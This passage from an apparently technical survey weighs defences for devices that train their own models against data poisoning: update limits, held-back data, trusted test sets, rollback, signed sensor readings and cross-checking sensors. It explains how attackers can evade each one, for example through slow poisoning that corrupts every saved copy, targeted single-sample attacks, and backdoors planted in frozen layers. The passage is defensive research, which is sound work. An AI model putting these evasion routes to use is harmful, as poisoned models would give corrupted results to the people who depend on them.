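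| 40% | 28.6% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 5.5% | 90.6% |

The defence helped only when every label was false, probably because it makes the extra copy by applying the attack again. With two classes, flipping a false label a second time restores the true one. On clean data, the same step adds a false label to every batch.

Several of the other scores are weak evidence of robustness. About 94.2% of the samples appear to belong to one class, and a classifier that always chose that class would get exactly the accuracy and F1 score reported for many of the models. Before installing a defence, an operator should therefore measure its effect on clean data and compare the result with that of a trivial classifier.

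### Limiting the size of each update

A device can also accept a suspicious sample but limit its effect. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that false samples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones. The difference was greater when they retrained an existing model, because it had already learned the clean samples.

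Hong and colleagues capped the length of each sample's gradient and added random noise. This halved the accuracy lost to randomly flipped labels and stopped a targeted attack that used a single false sample. Attackers who could use several false samples needed more of them to succeed. A stronger indiscriminate attack still worked, though Hong and colleagues consider it unrealistic.

In the pressure model, the false sample (2, 1.0) has a gradient of 2.4 when the weight is 1.1, so a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the weight by 0.24. If the device limits gradients to 0.4, the weight falls by only 0.04. But six such samples in a row still lower it by 0.24, and an attacker who reports 2.1 instead of 2.2 stays below the limit. The limit can also slow the model's adaptation to genuine drift, because a sensor that has suddenly changed also produces large gradients.

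The limit costs very little for a model that trains only its last layer. In the fan detector, each update to the trained weights β is a column k of 10 numbers multiplied by a row e of 800 errors. The length of the whole update is simply |k| × |e|, so the device never has to store it separately. It can then apply

new β = β + k·e × min(1, τ/(|k| × |e|))

The device should also limit the matching change to P. Otherwise it would update P as if it had fully learned the sample, and later genuine samples would have too little influence to correct the remaining error. The attack by Ino and colleagues could succeed even with both limits, because the drift alarm starts a new network, which needs large updates.

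A manufacturer can choose such settings before deployment. Bose and colleagues propose simulating many possible data distributions and choosing the settings that minimise

expected error on clean data + κ × proved limit on the attacker's gain

One defence pulls the model's estimate back towards zero at every update. For a running mean, a pull of strength σ multiplies the long-run estimate by 1/(1 + σ). With σ = 0.25, an attacker who could have shifted the estimate by 0.05 can shift it by only 0.04, but a true mean of 1 is also estimated as 0.8. Pulling towards a saved trusted value instead would avoid that error at first, but if the saved mean is 1.0 and the true mean moves to 1.1, the estimate settles at 1.08.

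### Training only a few layers

Most researchers who train only part of a network do so to save memory, not to resist poisoning. For example, the doctoral dissertation *Efficient On-Device Learning in Resource-Constrained Systems* (2025) uses sparse backpropagation, which skips some gradient calculations, to fit training on microcontrollers.

Training only the last layer of a model improves security as a side effect. The device runs each input through the frozen layers and trains the last layer on the result. Because the device never writes to the frozen layers, a saved copy is smaller, and the manufacturer can check those layers against a known digest (a short code computed from the data that changes if the data change). The method needs no labels beyond those already used for training, but the device can't adapt to changes that the frozen layers fail to represent.

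Training only the last layer does not prevent poisoning, as the attacks on the fan detector and on the cat and dog classifiers showed. A backdoor planted in the frozen layers before deployment would also remain there permanently.

### Holding data back until a check passes

A device can use its model on new data immediately but wait before training on them. Suppose a technician checks the pressure sensor and its reference instrument every Monday. The device would:

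1. put each new sample in a separate store and leave the model unchanged;
2. compare both instruments with a known pressure at the next inspection;
3. train on the stored samples if both pass, and delete them if either fails.

An attacker who tampers with the reference on Tuesday and restores it on Sunday passes both inspections. The delay also leaves the model up to a week behind genuine drift. This lag hardly matters for an ageing pressure sensor, but it would make wearable brain sensors much less useful because their signals change from one session to the next.

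An automatic check can run much sooner. The device could train only on samples that raise no alarm, as the water-plant detectors did, but some of the poisoned samples that Kravchik and colleagues designed passed that check.

Releasing data at unpredictable times could make the attacker's task harder. Kravchik and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know when the detector trains has to inject the poison repeatedly, and each attempt risks an alarm. The device needs only a random number generator for this, but nobody seems to have measured how much this defence helps.

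### Testing each new model

A small set of trusted samples lets the device test a new model before using it. One early method, RONI, tests the effect of each suspect sample separately. eCampusOntario, a provider of open textbooks, describes a version for spam filters that runs five rounds of training with and without a suspicious email. If including the email lowers performance on average, the filter treats it as an attack. This requires about ten training runs per email, which is too much work for most small devices.

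Testing once per cache takes much less computation. The device trains a copy of its model, runs the copy on the trusted samples, and switches to it only if the error stays below a limit. Suppose the device has 50 trusted samples, and poisoning raises the model's error rate from 5% to 15%. If the device rejects any model that makes six or more errors, it catches the poisoned model 78% of the time and rejects a normal one 4% of the time. Smaller changes are harder to detect. The false-alarm limit that Kloft and Laskov proposed needs several hundred genuine samples for the same reason.

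The device should compare each new model with a fixed standard, not with the previous model. If it allows each update to be one percentage point worse than the last, an attacker can make the model 20 points worse in 20 updates. A fixed standard goes out of date as the data drift, however, so someone has to replace the trusted samples from time to time.

A targeted attack can pass the test without affecting the result. Hong and colleagues note that RONI failed against such attacks because it relies on false samples lowering general accuracy. To catch one, the trusted set has to contain the case that the attacker wants to change. In the fan experiment, a recording of the unbalanced fan would have revealed the poisoning, because the poisoned network reproduced that vibration far too well. But the owner would need a recording of every fault that matters, and some faults may not have occurred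 yet.

### Rollback

Rollback is useful only if the device saves the right data at the right times. For the fan detector, a saved copy needs the matrix P as well as the trained weights. P shrinks as the detector learns, so combining old weights with a recent P would make the restored model adapt too slowly. The copy should also include the running mean that the drift detector uses. When rolling back, the device must also delete any extra network that an attack has created.

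A device with room for three copies of its model could keep one from yesterday, one from last week and one from last month. When someone discovers an attack, the device restores the newest copy that predates it, then retrains on any later data that is still considered reliable. Hu and Duan's check on successive updates could trigger this rollback automatically, but only for attacks that cause sudden changes.

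An attacker who poisons the data slowly over two months corrupts all three copies of the model. The factory model would still be clean, but restoring it erases everything the device has learned.

An attacker may exploit the rollback defence itself. If false data triggers a rollback every night, the device never adapts. The device should therefore limit automatic rollbacks and request help once it reaches the limit, preferably while continuing to use its last trusted model.

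### Checking where the data came from

Authentication can stop an attacker who impersonates a sensor or edits stored samples. In the simplest version, the sensor and the learning device share a secret key. The sensor sends each reading with a counter and a short code computed from the reading, the counter and the key. The learning device recomputes the code, rejects any message whose code doesn't match, and uses the counter to reject recorded messages that an attacker sends again.

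A defence that lets the sensor's software use a secret key fails if an attacker takes over that software. *SLAPP* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) addresses this with TrustZone-M, a hardware feature that separates a small protected part of a chip from its ordinary software. The ordinary software collects readings and trains the model, but it can't read the secret key or change the protected code.

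A server starts each step by sending an authenticated request. The protected part checks the request, blocks interruptions and computes a digest of the program in memory. The program then reads the sensor. Before it adds the reading to the training data, the protected part compares those data with a digest saved after the previous step to detect any change made since then. Finally, the protected part computes an authentication code for the program and its result, which the server verifies.

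Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes measured this on a microcontroller board with 256 kB of working memory. In their test, a smart meter collected energy readings and trained a small network to forecast demand.

| Cost on the board | Measured value |
|---|---|
| Protected working memory | 4.7 kB |
| Protected program storage | 17.4 kB |
| Collecting one reading | 0.68 s |
| One training run of five passes | 3.8 s, including about 3.1 s for the training itself |

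The system detected both simulated attacks on this training process, one that altered the stored readings and one that altered the trained weights. The figures above are for a version that uses a shared secret key. In a simpler test, public-key signatures took about 1 second per step, and signatures designed to resist quantum computers took about 20 seconds.

The reported increase in running time is roughly 1% or less, but that is relative to another secured design that runs the whole program in the protected part. Compared with an unprotected device, the defence also adds the 0.65 seconds needed to compute the digest of the program. That delay is trivial for a meter that takes hourly readings. It would use about 8% of the fan detector's eight seconds per reading, and it would be far too long for the motor monitor, which collects a batch in a third of a second, unless the monitor checked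 its program less often.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey that describes TLS, the usual protection for internet connections, as too computationally demanding for microcontrollers. The measurements in *SLAPP* show that at least one such board can authenticate individual readings, although it has special security hardware.

A correctly signed reading can still be false. The loudspeaker in the fan experiment makes the sensor register the wrong vibration, so an uncompromised program would sign the false reading. *SLAPP* also excludes invasive physical attacks. Someone who replaced the meter's measuring module could therefore feed false values to uncompromised software.

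Authentication is most useful against an attacker who reaches many devices over a network. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in a revised version of *SLAPP*, point out that service providers often deploy large numbers of identical devices. An attacker could use one software flaw to poison all of them at once, but poisoning them by playing sounds through a loudspeaker would require getting close to each device.

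### Comparing sensors

A second measurement makes a false physical signal easier to detect. *ADC-Bank* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses several analogue-to-digital converters, which turn a sensor's voltage into numbers, to detect sound injected into motion sensors.

Measuring at more than one rate can help, as the earlier aliasing example shows. A sound wave of 1,003 cycles a second looks like a vibration of 3 cycles a second to a device that takes 100 readings a second, but 13 cycles a second to one that takes 90. A real vibration of 3 cycles a second looks the same at both rates. A device could therefore compute a spectrum at each rate and skip any sample whose main peaks differ. This requires no labels and doesn't delay the model's adaptation to genuine changes.

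A second sensor of a different type could help in a similar way, but it uses more power and costs more money. Ino and colleagues cite an attack by Nashimoto and colleagues on a tilt sensor that combined several measurements using Kalman filtering, a standard technique. The attackers falsified the combined result by using several kinds of interference at once.

### A memory budget

A detector with 800 inputs, like the one in the fan experiment, and 10 hidden units has 8,000 trained weights. At four bytes each, the weights take up 32 kB, and a saved copy takes another 32 kB. One stored reading takes 3.2 kB, so 100 readings take 320 kB, more than the 264 kB of memory on the basic microcontroller board.

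| What the device stores | Size |
|---|---|
| Trained weights | 32 kB |
| Matrix P | 0.4 kB |
| Frozen weights into the middle layer | 32 kB |
| Current reading and its reconstruction | 6.4 kB |
| Two running means for the drift detector | 6.4 kB |
| One saved copy of the trained weights and P | 32.4 kB |
| Ten trusted readings | 32 kB |
| **Total** | **141.6 kB** |

About 122 kB remains for the program's other needs. Even if the device used all of that for held data, it could store only 38 readings. At eight seconds each, 38 consecutive readings cover about five minutes, far less than a week between inspections. Storing one reading an hour would extend that to a day and a half.

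The detector's update formula doesn't need old samples, which allows a solution that uses less memory. The device can train a second copy of the model on all new readings while it keeps using the first. If the next inspection finds no problem, the device switches to the second copy. Otherwise, it deletes that copy. This takes 32.4 kB however long the device waits for the inspection. The disadvantage is that nobody can later inspect the readings or remove only the suspicious ones.

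Moving the frozen weights, the saved copy and the trusted readings to flash storage would free more working memory. Flash wears out after a limited number of rewrites, but these items rarely change. The second copy of the model changes with every reading, so it is better kept in working memory.

Even the basic board has enough memory to hold back data when the inputs are small. Each of the motor monitor's readings has 32 values, so 100 readings take only 12.8 kB.

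### Matching defences to devices

Authentication is the only defence here with published measurements from a microcontroller that both collects and trains on data. For larger boards, *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) measured the computing resources used by detectors that learn to inspect new products one after another, but not how poisoned data affects them. One detector took 0.63 seconds per image on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small Linux computer, and stored 7.1 MB for each new task. At that speed, testing it on 100 trusted images would take about a minute.

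No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested filters, update limits, trusted test sets or rollback against data poisoning on a device that trains its own model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues review 71 works on the security of models that run on devices, but deliberately leave out training.

For a microcontroller with the detector above, a sensible starting point is to limit each update, keep one saved copy, and test a second copy on trusted readings before using it. A second measurement is probably more useful than signatures if an attacker could get close to the sensor, but signatures are probably more useful if the main risk is an attack over the network.

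A Linux gateway has enough memory for thousands of readings and many saved models, so its main constraint is a shortage of trusted labels. A phone can leave the larger tests to its server, which can also clip or trim the updates from many phones before combining them. But the server then becomes a target, because anyone who controls it can send a poisoned model to every phone.

In the table, M marks an entry that rests on measurements and R one that rests on reasoning.

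| Defence | What it needs | Microcontroller | Linux gateway | Phone with a server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slab filter | Labels and clean starting data | Fits, 3.2 kB for 800 inputs (R) | Fits (R) | Server can recompute the class centres (R) |
| Update limit | A well-chosen limit | Fits, with little extra computation (R) | Fits (R) | On the server, stops enlarged updates but not patient backdoors (M, simulated) |
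| Training only the last layer | Useful frozen layers | Fits, since a GAP9 board can train all layers of a small network (M) | Fits (R) | Fits (R) |
| Holding data back | A later check | A few dozen large readings, or a second copy of the model (R) | Thousands of readings (R) | Phone stores data and server requests the check (R) |
| Trusted test set | Trusted samples, including the cases that matter | About ten large readings (R) | About a minute for 100 images (M, speed only) | Larger tests on the server (R) |
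| Rollback | An estimate of when the attack began | One to three copies of a small model (R) | Many copies (R) | Long history on the server (R) |
| Authentication | Protected keys | 4.7 kB and 0.7 s per reading, with TrustZone-M and a server (M) | Fits (R) | Fits, and the server can verify (R) |
| Comparing sensors | An independent measurement | One extra sensor or converter (R) | Several sensors (R) | Limited to the phone's own sensors (R) |
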